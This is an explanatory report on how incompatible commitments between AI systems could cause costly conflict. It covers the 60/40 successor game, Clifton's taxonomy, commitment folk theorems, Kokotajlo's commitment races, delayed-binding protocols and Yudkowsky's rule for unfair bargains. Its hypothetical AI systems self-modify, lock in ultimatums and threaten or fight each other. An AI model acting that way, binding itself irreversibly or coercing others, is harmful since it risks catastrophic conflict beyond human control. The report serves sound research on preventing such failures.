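# Conflict from incompatible commitments between AI systems, and ways to avoid it

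## How incompatible commitments lead to conflict

A commitment binds an agent's future behaviour in a way the agent cannot undo, even if the commitment turns out badly. Commitments by two or more agents are incompatible when no outcome satisfies them all, and carrying them out then produces a conflict, even if the agents are neither hostile nor stupid. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that a bargainer can gain by restricting its own options, and most of the theory since then concerns firms, negotiators and states. AI safety researchers have taken up the idea because AI systems may be able to bind themselves far more tightly than people can.

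The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems, gives an example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems contest a resource, and each can build a successor agent and lock it into demanding 60% of the total. Checking what the other side has built takes time, so both systems may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done the same. The demands could not both be met, because they add up to 120% of the resource.

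Such a demand is effective when it is credible, meaning that others have good reason to believe the agent will stick to it. Humans struggle to make demands credible because a negotiator who swears never to accept less can usually change her mind. An AI system might do it by deploying a subagent bound to instructions that anyone can audit. The essay *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* catalogues mechanisms of this kind and treats the ability to make credible commitments as a fundamental change to the game theory of bargaining.

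Researchers have made three main proposals for designing commitments that clash less often or do less damage when they clash. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested a rule for deciding how often to accept an unfair bargain. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements (2021, 2022), and Julian Stastny and co-authors proposed norm-adaptive policies (2021).

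### The 60/40 game

The Center's agenda gives no payoffs for its example, so the numbers and arithmetic below are this report's own illustration.

Suppose that 100 units are at stake and that each system, A and B, can lock its successor into one of two demands, 60 or 40. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each side receives what it demanded. If they add up to more, the successors fight and neither side gets anything. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

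| | B demands 60 | B demands 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 60** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **A demands 40** | 40, 60 | 40, 40 |

A must choose without seeing B's choice. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B demanding 60. Demanding 40 is compatible with anything B might do, so it yields 40 for certain. Demanding 60 yields 60 with probability 1 − *p* and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 60(1 − *p*). Demanding 60 is the better choice when 60(1 − *p*) > 40, that is, when *p* < 1/3.

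Suppose each system believes there is a one in four chance that the other will demand 60. Demanding 60 then has an expected payoff of 45, while the lower demand guarantees 40. Both systems therefore demand 60, and both get 0. Each maximised its expected payoff given its beliefs, yet each would have preferred any other outcome in the table.

If B reasons as A does, a belief that leads A to demand 60 should also make A suspect that B will demand 60. The standard way to model this kind of foresight is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The 60/40 game has three. In one, A demands 60 and B demands 40, and in another the roles are reversed. Both of these are efficient, meaning that no Pareto improvement (a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off) is possible. But A prefers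 the first and B prefers the second. A situation with several efficient agreements over which the parties have opposed preferences is called a bargaining problem, and foresight alone does not tell either party which agreement the other is heading for.

The remaining equilibrium is mixed: each system demands 60 with probability 1/3, which leaves the other indifferent between its two demands. Both demand 60, and so conflict, one time in nine (1/3 × 1/3). Four times in nine, both demand 40 and leave 20 units unclaimed. Each system gets 40 on average, which it could have had for certain by demanding 40. So the systems can end up in conflict even when each accurately judges how likely the other is to demand 60.

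Letting each agent also demand 50 adds an appealing equilibrium at 50–50. But the other three equilibria remain, and the new one helps only if both agents regard 50 as the obvious split.

The chance of conflict depends a good deal on the size of the demands and the harm a fight would do. If the agents choose between demanding 80 and demanding 20, the bold demand is better whenever *p* is below 3/4, and in the mixed equilibrium the two sides collide nine times in sixteen. If the choice is again between 60 and 40, but a fight leaves each side with a loss of 140 units instead of with nothing, the threshold falls from 1/3 to 1/10 and equilibrium collisions happen once in a hundred. Fear of a terrible conflict makes the agents more careful, but it doesn't reduce the chance of that conflict to zero.

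If B could verify A's demand for 60 before making its own commitment, B would settle for 40, since 40 is better than nothing. Whoever commits first and visibly therefore gets the larger share, so each side has a reason to commit before the other does (a *commitment race*).

### Why rational agents fight at all

It is puzzling that rational parties would fight when fighting leaves all of them worse off, and political scientists have studied this puzzle in the case of war. In the influential article *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) showed that under very broad conditions there are settlements that both sides would prefer to fighting. In his example, two states can either divide $100 by agreement or each pay $20 to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so any division from $31–$69 to $69–$31 is better for both than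 war.

More generally, suppose A's share of what is in dispute can be anything from 0 to 1. Let *w* be A's chance of winning a war, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be what each side would lose by fighting, whoever wins. If neither side likes or dislikes risk for its own sake, both prefer any division between *w* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *w* + *c*<sub>B</sub> to war. The width of this range is the sum of the two losses, so more destructive wars leave more room for a deal. Fearon's argument assumes only that there is a true probability of victory, that neither side seeks risk for its own sake, and that the sides can divide what they are fighting over. Under these assumptions, explaining a war means explaining what stopped the two sides from agreeing on a division in this range.

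He found two answers compelling. States may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. He also considered goods that the parties cannot divide, such as a throne, but thought this explanation weak in practice because the parties can usually pay compensation, link the dispute to another issue or draw lots. He noted that Mafia dons have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts among families.

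In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), Jesse Clifton applied this analysis to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems with broad, human-level or greater abilities. He defined costly conflict as an outcome that all the agents involved like less than some other available outcome. He assumed that the agents maximise expected utility and traced costly conflict between them to three causes.

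One cause of conflict is private information, as in Fearon's account. A country that does not know how hard its neighbour will fight may reasonably gamble on an easy victory and turn out to be wrong. If each side could learn exactly how willing the other was to fight, peaceful equilibria would become possible. But disclosure may be technically hard, or may give the opponent an advantage, as when proving one's military strength means revealing how a secret weapon works.

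Another cause is the inability to commit to peace. The textbook case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The players would sign a binding contract to cooperate, but without one they defect. Clifton's other cases include a declining power that attacks a rising one because the rising one cannot commit to restraint, and two countries that would like to settle who owns a holy site by lottery but know that the loser would have no reason to honour the result.

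Miscoordination is the remaining cause, and Clifton's central example of it is incompatible commitments. Peaceful equilibria exist, and the agents may know this, but they fail to arrive at the same one. Each agent commits to accepting only certain settlements and to punishing a counterpart who refuses them. It chooses how narrow to make that set while uncertain about what the counterpart is choosing. For some beliefs the best choice is a narrow set, and two narrow sets may have no settlement in common. The 60/40 game fits this description. Both systems can make commitments, and neither hides its strength or preferences, since both know every number in the table. The only thing A doesn't know is which commitment B is making at the same moment.

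Clifton believes that these three causes cover every case of costly conflict between rational agents, apart from a few implausible edge cases. His full taxonomy includes the edge cases, and he argues informally, without a proof, that it is exhaustive. The boundaries between the three causes are not always clear. In the full taxonomy, miscoordination covers agents who are out of equilibrium, each mistaken about the other's strategy. This describes the two systems that both put the chance at one in four, but not the mixed equilibrium, where beliefs are correct and collisions still occur. The taxonomy has a separate entry for agents who settle into an inefficient equilibrium although a better one is available. Private information can also produce clashing demands. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) describes a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford in which each bargainer privately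 knows how much it would lose by backing down from a demand. When a large loss is improbable, every equilibrium of the model carries some chance of disagreement. In all these cases, as in the plain 60/40 game, each party stakes out a position before it knows how firmly the other has staked out its own.

### Why credibility and disclosure are not enough

Advanced AI systems might avoid some conflicts because they could be much better than humans at proving what they know and at binding themselves. An AI system could let a counterpart inspect copies of it until the counterpart was satisfied about which commitments it had made. Two systems could also jointly build a successor whose only goal was to carry out their treaty. Clifton takes these possibilities seriously as remedies for private information and for the inability to commit to peace, but he doubts that early systems would have these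 abilities in time.

Disclosure and credibility help much less with incompatible commitments. Disclosure lets B learn what A has committed to, but only after A has done it, and by then B may have committed as well. Perfect credibility makes things worse in one respect, because it guarantees that both successors will go through with the fight. With weaker commitments, the two sides might notice the clash and back down. Clifton therefore warns that making AI systems better able to commit could raise the risk of this kind of conflict while lowering the risk of others. He claims that agents will sometimes have to commit under uncertainty about each other's commitments, however good their tools. How often this happens depends on whether they can safely wait, and the 60/40 game assumes that they cannot.

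A more promising tool is the conditional commitment, whose content depends on what the other agent has committed to. Shops make conditional commitments when they advertise that they will match any competitor's price. The most flexible setting for them is a program game, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before acting. A program might cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma if and only if the other program is committed to doing the same. This solves the problem of being unable to commit to peace, but each player must still choose a program without seeing what the other will submit.

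The obvious conditional fix for the 60/40 game is for A to commit to demanding 60 unless it verifies that B has made an incompatible commitment, in which case A drops to 40. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers a fix of this sort but doubts that it is enough, because each system may reason that showing it will back down gives its counterpart an incentive to demand more, and may therefore stick with an unconditional demand.

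The payoffs support that doubt. A *firm* policy demands 60 unconditionally, while a *soft* policy demands 60 but drops to 40 if it detects a clash. When a firm policy meets a soft one, the firm policy gets 60 and the soft one gets 40. Two soft policies get 40 each because both give way, and two firm policies get nothing. These payoffs match the table, with firm in place of 60 and soft in place of 40, so the same threshold of 1/3 applies. The bargaining problem has moved from the choice of demand to the choice of policy.

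Soft policies can do better if they split the resource 50–50 when they meet each other. If *p* is now the chance that the other side is firm, being firm is worth 60(1 − *p*) and being soft is worth 50(1 − *p*) + 40*p*. Being firm is then better only when *p* is below 1/5. This is an improvement, but two agents who each put the chance at one in ten will still both be firm and end up in conflict.

Clifton suggests extending the idea to a hierarchy of conditional commitments, in which agents whose commitments clash at one level use a bargaining process at the next level to settle the dispute. He presents this as a partial solution. It works only if both agents have built the next level and neither has committed to refusing it.

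### What the commitment folk theorem guarantees

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives a general account of how much conditional commitments can achieve in principle in two-player games. In its model, each player chooses a commitment device, which then determines the player's action based on the other player's device.

A commitment device should respond to the other side's device, not to the action it produces. Otherwise, two conditional commitments can be impossible to keep together. If two shops each promise to undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. When devices respond only to devices, every combination has a definite result. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a divorce that has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates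 with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards anyone else. It is an equilibrium for both spouses to hire flexible lawyers, because if one switched to a tough lawyer, the other's lawyer would become aggressive.

The theorem generalises this. A player's security level is the lowest payoff that the other player can force on it. For any finite two-player game, there is a set of commitment devices such that every feasible pair of payoffs that gives both players at least their security levels results from some Nash equilibrium in the choice of devices. Feasible payoffs include those that the players can reach only by drawing lots together. Either player may also decline to commit and play the original game.

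The proof constructs devices to which each player submits a proposed agreement (a probability distribution over joint actions), a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two proposals are identical, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw an outcome from the agreed distribution. A player who picks its number uniformly at random makes the draw fair whatever number the other picks. If the proposals differ, each device plays its player's fallback. In equilibrium, both players propose the same agreement and choose fallbacks that hold each other to their security levels. Proposing something else triggers this punishment, so neither player gains by deviating.

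In the 60/40 game, each side's security level is 40, because a player can always get 40 by demanding it and an opponent can prevent the player from getting more by demanding 60. The theorem therefore implies that there are many efficient equilibria, including one in which A receives 60, one in which B does, one in which they toss a coin and expect 50 each, and many between these. The wasteful outcome in which each receives 40 is also an equilibrium outcome.

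But suppose A proposes the agreement that gives A 60, while B proposes the one that gives B 60. The proposals do not match, so both successors use their fallbacks. A suitable fallback for punishing a deviator in this game is to demand 60. Both successors therefore demand 60, and both sides get nothing. The punishment that makes each agreement stable causes conflict when the players have settled on different agreements.

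Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria still require a high degree of coordination, because there are so many of them. They compare the situation to a real estate office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. Such a match is hard to imagine without communication, but they think it fairly likely after some non-binding talk, as it is in ordinary business. The comparison is fair for a buyer and seller who can meet before they sign and walk away if they disagree. It is much less reassuring for AI systems that commit before they talk, or that use the talk to announce commitments they have already made.

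The same paper describes a way to share something that can't be divided. Two players each insist or yield. If exactly one insists, that player gets a payoff of 3 and the other gets 2; otherwise both get 0. The players can sign a contract under which each submits a 1 or a 2 in a sealed envelope. If the numbers match, one designated player gets to insist, and if they differ, the other does. A player who picks at random secures an expected 2.5 whatever the opponent does. This lottery works without a mediator to flip a coin, but both players still have to sign the contract, and a player who hopes for the full 3 may hold out for a different one.

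*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) later extended the theorem by adding devices that reveal private information if the other side commits to an agreement. It proved a folk theorem giving sufficient conditions for an efficient outcome in that setting. Like the earlier theorem, this one shows that a good equilibrium is available, but the agents still have to choose it.

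Another approach is to restrict which commitment devices the players may use. *Commitment Design* (Xiong, 2018), a preliminary paper, claims that a suitable commitment protocol can always achieve Pareto efficiency, whereas the folk theorem's equilibria include wasteful ones. This approach requires someone to set the protocol before the players commit. Kalai and colleagues left open whether commitment devices would come from an outside body or from the players themselves. Two rival AI systems that build successors before either can inspect the other's work have no outside body to set the protocol for them.

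## Why agents may commit too early

The two systems in the 60/40 example clash because each binds itself before it knows what the other has done. Waiting could prevent this, but a rational agent may still commit early, partly because of what it gains by binding itself.

### How giving up freedom wins concessions

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, asked how bargainers ever settle on one agreement. Each side would rather concede a little more than have no deal, and the other side knows it, so neither can find a stopping point by logic alone. Schelling answered that a bargainer can create one by visibly and irreversibly giving up the freedom to concede more.

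Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this but would take $16,000 if he had to. If the buyer says he will go no higher than $16,000, the seller has little reason to believe him. But the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would walk away, and the seller does best to accept $16,000. The seller can still offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, however, so the strength of a commitment depends on how hard it is to renegotiate.

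Schelling then imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer absolutely binding. There the first party to make a firm offer wins, since the other can only accept or refuse and does better to accept. If the parties bargain by letter, an offer binds its writer when he signs it, but the other party does not learn of it until the letter arrives. Both may sign incompatible offers before either hears from the other, and then there is no sale.

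When mail is slow, a bargainer who can't be reached also has an advantage. The other side's commitments can't deter him because he won't hear of them in time. His ignorance can help him if the other side knows about it, because it then also knows that only its own restraint can prevent a stalemate.

### The commitment races argument

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that advantages of this kind could push powerful AI systems to bind themselves much too soon. His argument concerns agents he calls consequentialists, which choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent ignores how its present options came about, so it treats a threat only as information about what will happen if it refuses.

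In Kokotajlo's terms, this makes consequentialists both bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they will give in to a credible threat when defying it would be worse. Reputation usually restrains both tendencies, since even a consequentialist won't give in to a threat if doing so will invite more threats. But when the stakes are high enough, or reputation matters little, an agent that commits first can dictate terms to one that commits later. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other must now swerve or crash.

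Committing "first" here mostly means committing before learning what the other side has committed to. Suppose A commits on Monday and B commits on Tuesday, having learned nothing about A. B is no more inclined to yield than if it had committed on Sunday. If B had looked at what A had done, it would have found that yielding was its best option. And if A expects B to look before committing, A has more reason to make a tough commitment. Information about the other side, which is normally useful, can therefore weaken B's position.

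An agent can put itself at a disadvantage by thinking about its likely opponents, just as it can by observing them. If it reasons carefully, it may work out what they have committed to, and from then on it will do best to accommodate them. So it has a motive to commit before it has thought very far. Kokotajlo grants that it also has a motive to keep thinking, since a hasty commitment may be a bad one, but he claims that the race to commit first will make it commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either grabbing most of a growing pot or passing. Both gain if they keep passing, but each does better by grabbing just before the other does.

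In his example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then, purely for protection, modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped to gain. When they meet many years later, a request that seems reasonable to one counts as bullying to the other, and they end up in an all-out war.

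Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent system could make this obvious mistake, because the race makes agents commit when they know less than they will later. A system that is wiser than people overall may still lack the relevant wisdom when it commits.

People seldom ruin each other this way, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI systems might. They could make more binding and credible commitments than people can, just by editing their own code, and some may be hard to retaliate against. Reputation may restrain them less, partly because a single threat could be so devastating. As a toddler, a friend of his used to tell her parents she would hold her breath until they gave her candy. He asks what would have happened if she could have made any commitment credible.

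Kokotajlo thinks the pressure is strongest in *acausal* bargaining, where agents deal with each other by predicting each other's behaviour without any contact. Agents can't bluff in this setting, because others base their decisions on predictions of what they are thinking. Agents also have an incentive to become *updateless*, which means sticking to the policy they would have chosen before learning what they now know. He compares this to making many commitments at once.

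He described his claims as strong but weakly held, and he did not predict that disastrous commitments would be the normal outcome. The argument has no formal model, so it can't be used to estimate how much too early an agent would commit. It also depends on what each agent believes about the others, because committing early helps only if the other side has not yet committed and will then yield. Against an opponent that has already committed, or that would rather fight than yield, a tough commitment gains nothing and may start a war.

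### When impasse is equilibrium play

In Crawford's 1982 model, which Dutta calls the first formal treatment of Schelling's idea, bargainers know these odds exactly and still risk an impasse. Two players announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each player learns how much it would lose by backing down, then either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer.

In Dutta's version, a player who backs down loses either nothing or, with probability *q*, more than the whole prize. A player facing the high loss always sticks to their commitment. Dutta shows that for any *q* between 0 and 1 there is an equilibrium in which the players reach an impasse with probability *q*², the chance that both face the high loss. When *q* is below 1/2, the risk of impasse is unavoidable.

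Some illustrative numbers show what tempts the players. Let 100 units be at stake, let *q* be 1/5, and let each player demand either 50 or 60. When demands clash and only one player is free to back down, that player accepts the other's offer. When both are free, each takes what the other offered and they split the remainder equally. When neither is free, both get nothing. The average payoffs, with A's first, are:

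| | B demands 60 | B demands 50 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 60** | 48, 48 | 52.8, 43.2 |
| **A demands 50** | 43.2, 52.8 | 50, 50 |

A does better by demanding 60 whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so both demand 60. One time in 25, neither can back down and they lose the whole prize, so each averages 48 when they could have had 50 for certain. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither player has misjudged anything.

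A 2008 model by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen, which Dutta contrasts with his own, removes the option of backing down. Each negotiator can attempt a binding commitment at a small cost, and the attempt succeeds with a fixed probability, regardless of how much the negotiator demands. If success is uncertain and the cost is low, both negotiators try to commit to taking everything, and conflict follows whenever both succeed. This result is stronger than showing that a bad equilibrium exists, because both negotiators trying to take everything is the only outcome left after repeatedly discarding every strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the other side does.

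Suppose A and B are dividing a prize of 100 units, and B tries to commit to taking all of it. If B succeeds, A gets nothing, whether or not A has committed too. If B fails, A gets the whole prize if it has committed and only a share otherwise. A should therefore try to commit too, provided that trying takes few resources. If each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, both succeed 81% of the time, and two evenly matched negotiators average 9.5 units each, minus the value of the resources they use in trying.

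If attempts to commit never fail and A is sure that B will commit, A gains nothing by committing too, and it saves the cost by giving in. Three outcomes then remain possible: A takes everything, B takes everything, or there is a high probability of conflict. Perfect reliability therefore allows a peaceful but very lopsided outcome, and the agents still have to work out which of them will give in.

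Miettinen and Perea's *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* attributes the unavoidable clash in the 2008 model to two assumptions, that negotiators can attempt commitments only before negotiating and that the attempts may fail. Changing other assumptions can also remove the clash. In Dutta's model, the cost of backing down can take any value in a range, and both sides observe the costs almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. A larger demand then leaves the opponent less to accept, so the opponent is more likely to stick to its own demand. This extra penalty for demanding more can be enough to prevent impasse. Impasse never happens in equilibrium in this model if both sides face the same uncertain cost, or if their costs are independent and tend to be high.

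How long commitments last also matters. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models commitments that lapse at random and negotiators who can make new ones. The two sides open with incompatible offers and hold out until one commitment lapses, so they reach agreement, but late. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* shows that as commitments become very weak, every equilibrium approaches a generalised form of the Nash bargaining solution. An AI system that permanently locks its successor into a demand is at the opposite extreme from the negotiators in both papers.

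*Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* covers bargaining among more than two parties, who can declare in advance that they will reject any proposal giving them less than some threshold. An inefficient equilibrium always exists if agreement has to be unanimous, while every equilibrium is efficient under majority rule. Two rival AI systems are effectively bargaining under unanimity, since neither can outvote the other.

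### What people do in the laboratory

These models assume that bargainers care only about their own payoffs, but people in experiments are less aggressive than such bargainers would be. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of participants divide 12 euros. A proposer made an offer and a responder set the least she would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

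In one version of the game, the responder could first announce an irrevocable minimum. A self-interested responder should demand 10 euros, since the proposer does no worse by agreeing than by refusing. Responders in the experiment asked for about half, or slightly more. When both sides could commit at the same time, their commitments clustered around an even split. In later rounds, pairs who could commit lost almost no money, while pairs playing without commitments still lost a good deal to rejected offers. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the pattern.

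Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014), in *To Commit or not to Commit?*, tested a model in which one party's advance commitment makes agreement less likely when costs are private information. The effect was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for participants who were not maximising their payoffs. An experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024), which Chlaß and Miettinen summarise, is less comforting. Responders' commitments did not depend on whether they knew what the proposer had committed to, so the danger of a clash did not seem to make them more careful.

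An even split was the obvious agreement for Chlaß and Miettinen's participants, and they were playing for a few euros. Their restraint is good evidence that a shared idea of fairness can keep commitments compatible. It is much weaker evidence about agents with different ideas of fairness, like those in Kokotajlo's example.

### Is there any hurry?

The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that the time pressure Kokotajlo describes does not exist. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) The post considers agents that learn about each other by simulating each other. Since such an agent can choose when to look at the other side's commitment, it should think for as long as it likes, then commit, and only then look. The only other deadline comes when an agent has spent so much computation on its decision that no one else has enough computation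 to simulate it, and that deadline is hardly urgent.

If agents can do this, they gain nothing by moving early, because nobody yields to a commitment they have not seen. Kokotajlo's supporters might point to very simple agents that cannot back down, which the post likens to rocks with ultimatums. The reply is that such an agent either has no power or was created by something more intelligent, which is then the real bargaining partner.

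Two agents that commit without looking at what the other does can still make incompatible demands, so the post recommends penalties proportional to how far the demands conflict. Suppose each side demands 51% of a pie. Each side destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share is below 51%. Each round of destruction leaves both sides further below 51% and triggers a smaller round, until both are left with 47%.

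The second penalty is there to deter greed. Without it, a side could gamble on demanding 70%, because at worst its opponent would cut it back to 49%, the most it could have got by asking for less.

The same rule works badly when the demands clash more. If each side asks for *e* percentage points more than half, each ends up with 50 − 3*e* percent. Two demands for 60% leave each side with 20%, and two demands for two-thirds leave both with nothing. If one side demands 60% and the other 51%, they end up with 38% and 29% respectively, so the greedier side does better. The scheme works well only if the two sides already have nearly the same idea of a fair split. Both must also have adopted graded penalties, since adopting them doesn't protect a side whose opponent has committed to all-out war.

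The argument against time pressure has a more basic weakness, and its author added two retractions to the post within days. In the first, on 13 April 2025, the author conceded that an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately enough to be influenced before committing. The author still gave the solution a 75% chance of working.

The second, on 16 April, described a potentially fatal flaw. An agent that commits without looking could add an exception to its policy for any opponent that locked in an ultimatum before it could have known about the exception. The agent would yield to such an opponent. This seems harmless, because an exception nobody knew about cannot have tempted anyone to lock in an ultimatum, and it avoids fights with opponents that can no longer change course. But if agents reason this way, locking in an ultimatum without thinking is a winning strategy after all.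 The author then made only a weaker claim, that graded penalties can stop a small overlap from growing into a disaster.

A reader of the post suggested another reason why races might end fairly. Refusing an unfair ultimatum penalises the earlier decision to issue it, even if the agent that issued it can no longer back down. This explanation works only if whoever made that decision anticipated the refusal. The post's author thought it might be the better explanation, but also became less certain that races do end fairly.

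### Commitments that bind only after a delay

Another way to deal with haste is to let agents commit early but give them time to reconsider. In the *boomerang protocol*, agents register their commitments with a shared authority, such as a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly) or a powerful international body. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, and the agent may withdraw it before then. In the game of Chicken, a driver who threw out the steering wheel would get one last chance to catch it as it flew back.

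Suppose Alice registers a commitment to drive straight. A second later, without seeing hers, Bob registers the same commitment. Before their delay ends, each sends the authority a final decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, encoded so that nobody else can read it yet. Only Bob, whose delay ends later, may make his decision depend on Alice's. His safe choice is to withdraw if she keeps hers. When the decisions become public, Alice has kept her commitment, Bob's has lapsed, and he swerves.

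The secrecy stops Alice and Bob from frightening each other by revealing a final decision while there is still time to react. The protocol enforces this secrecy by letting anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment.

Another rule lets Alice make her decision depend on a later offer from Bob. Suppose winning is worth 10 to Alice, and Bob loses 20 if he swerves. Bob could propose that they both stop, that he publicly admit she is the braver driver, and that he pay her 1. She would get 11 and he would lose only 1, so both would be better off than under their hasty commitments.

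Alice comes out ahead because she registered a second earlier, so everybody still has a reason to register as soon as possible. But the protocol gives agents who rushed time to discover whether their commitments clash, which may not be obvious, and to avoid the worst result.

Agents can also start new races within the protocol. An agent can hint that it does not intend to withdraw by submitting its final decision immediately, so the rules may have to forbid very early submissions. Bob may also drive on regardless, either because he hopes Alice will back down or because he wants a reputation for ruthlessness.

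The delay works only if the authority enforcing it rejects commitments that take effect at once, and if agents find it difficult to make credible commitments anywhere else. If everyone already uses the same register, commitments made outside it may be less credible. Participants could also penalise agents that commit elsewhere, but this uses resources, and each would prefer to leave it to the others. An agent could still cheat within the system by announcing its decision publicly and paying a trusted proxy to encode and submit it.

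Rival AI systems that can lock in successors on their own hardware do not need a register. They would have to adopt the protocol before either became faster or more ruthless than the other, because a system with such an advantage would have little reason to give it up.

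## Yudkowsky's rule for accepting unfair bargains

AI systems with plenty of time to think can still clash if they disagree about what is fair, as the two systems in Kokotajlo's example do. An agent that always gives way in these disagreements encourages others to disagree with it, while one that never does will fight everyone whose idea of fairness differs from its own. Yudkowsky (2013) proposed a middle course in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. An agent can accept a bargain it considers unfair, as long as the other side also gets less than it would have under the bargain the agent considers fair.

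### The four-round example

The post begins with a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. A player who defects while the other cooperates gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. The players can read each other's source code, so they can reach binding agreements without an outside enforcer. If both cooperate in every round, each gets a total of 12. If both defect in every round, which is the Nash equilibrium, each gets 8.

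Suppose A reads B's code and finds that B will cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, provided that A cooperates in all four. A would then get 9 points and B would get 14. If B predicts that A will refuse, B will defect in every round and both will get 8. Accepting would gain A one point, and the outcome would be efficient, but Yudkowsky considers it obvious that A should refuse. If A's code accepts this bargain, anyone who can read the code will offer it to A and will never offer the bargain that gives both sides 12.

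Instead of trying to exploit anybody, B may sincerely believe that (12, 12) favours A too much and that (11, 13) would be fair. (These figures are approximate. If the players draw lots between (12, 12) and (9, 14), B can get at most 12⅔ when A gets 11, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A still shouldn't accept (11, 13), because B would then gain a point by holding that opinion, and so would anyone who merely claimed to hold it.

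However, A can safely accept (10, 11). B gets 11, which is less than the 12 it would have got by agreeing with A about fairness, so B has not gained by disagreeing. B can safely accept for the same reason, because A's 10 is less than the 11 that B thought A deserved. Both players get more than 8, although each thinks the other has been unreasonable.

The players could reach (10, 11) by agreeing to a lottery in which they cooperate throughout with probability 45%, let B defect once with probability 20%, and defect throughout with probability 35%. The chance of defecting throughout is pure waste, and this waste removes the reward for a skewed idea of fairness.

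Yudkowsky and others had written a more general principle on a whiteboard at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research group. Given a fair outcome N, a rational agent should do worse than N only if its opponent does too. If bargaining fails, the agent should do worse than the Nash equilibrium only if its opponent does too. The second condition rules out giving in to blackmail, because a successful blackmailer ends up better off than with no deal, and the victim ends up worse off. Yudkowsky called the definition of N "magical" because he simply assumed the agent had one.

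### Lists of concessions

An agent applies the rule by listing the outcomes it would accept, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later outcome is worse for both sides. In Yudkowsky's example, (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), the agent loses two points at each step and the other side loses one. The bargain becomes more unfair to the agent, but the other side never gains from the unfairness. If the terms become too unfair, the agent can stop well before the Nash equilibrium and treat that equilibrium as a last resort.

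Suppose A uses this list and B, who thinks (97, 103) is fair, uses a similar one:

| Step | A would accept | B would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100, 100 | 97, 103 |
| 1 | 98, 99 | 96, 101 |
| 2 | 96, 98 | 95, 99 |
| 3 | 94, 97 | 94, 97 |

The lists meet at (94, 97). Because of the disagreement, A gets three points less than B thought A deserved, and B gets three points less than A thought B deserved.

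If A had started from a greedier idea of fairness, (102, 98), and conceded at the same rate, the lists would have met at (92, 93). So A can't gain by exaggerating. But if A had started from a more generous idea, (99, 101), they would have met at (95, 99), and A would have been a point better off. An agent therefore does better by being more generous when its opponent's list is already fixed. Yudkowsky advises against this because opponents will adjust their claims to exploit an agent known for its flexible idea of fairness. For the same reason, an agent shouldn't tailor its list to the claim it faces.

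Yudkowsky warns that an agent must count the other side's costs and other opportunities when it works out whether a concession really leaves that side worse off. Suppose a seller of paperclips agrees to an unfairly low price but supplies only half as many as the buyer wants, so that the buyer gains less than from a fair deal. If the buyer can get the same offer next door, it ends up with all the paperclips it wanted for less than the fair price.

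### Accepting with a probability

In a comment on the 2013 post, a reader suggested that A could accept (11, 13) itself, but only 80% of the time. A would then get 10.4 on average, and B would get 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as under A's idea of fairness. B therefore neither gains nor loses by insisting on its own terms.

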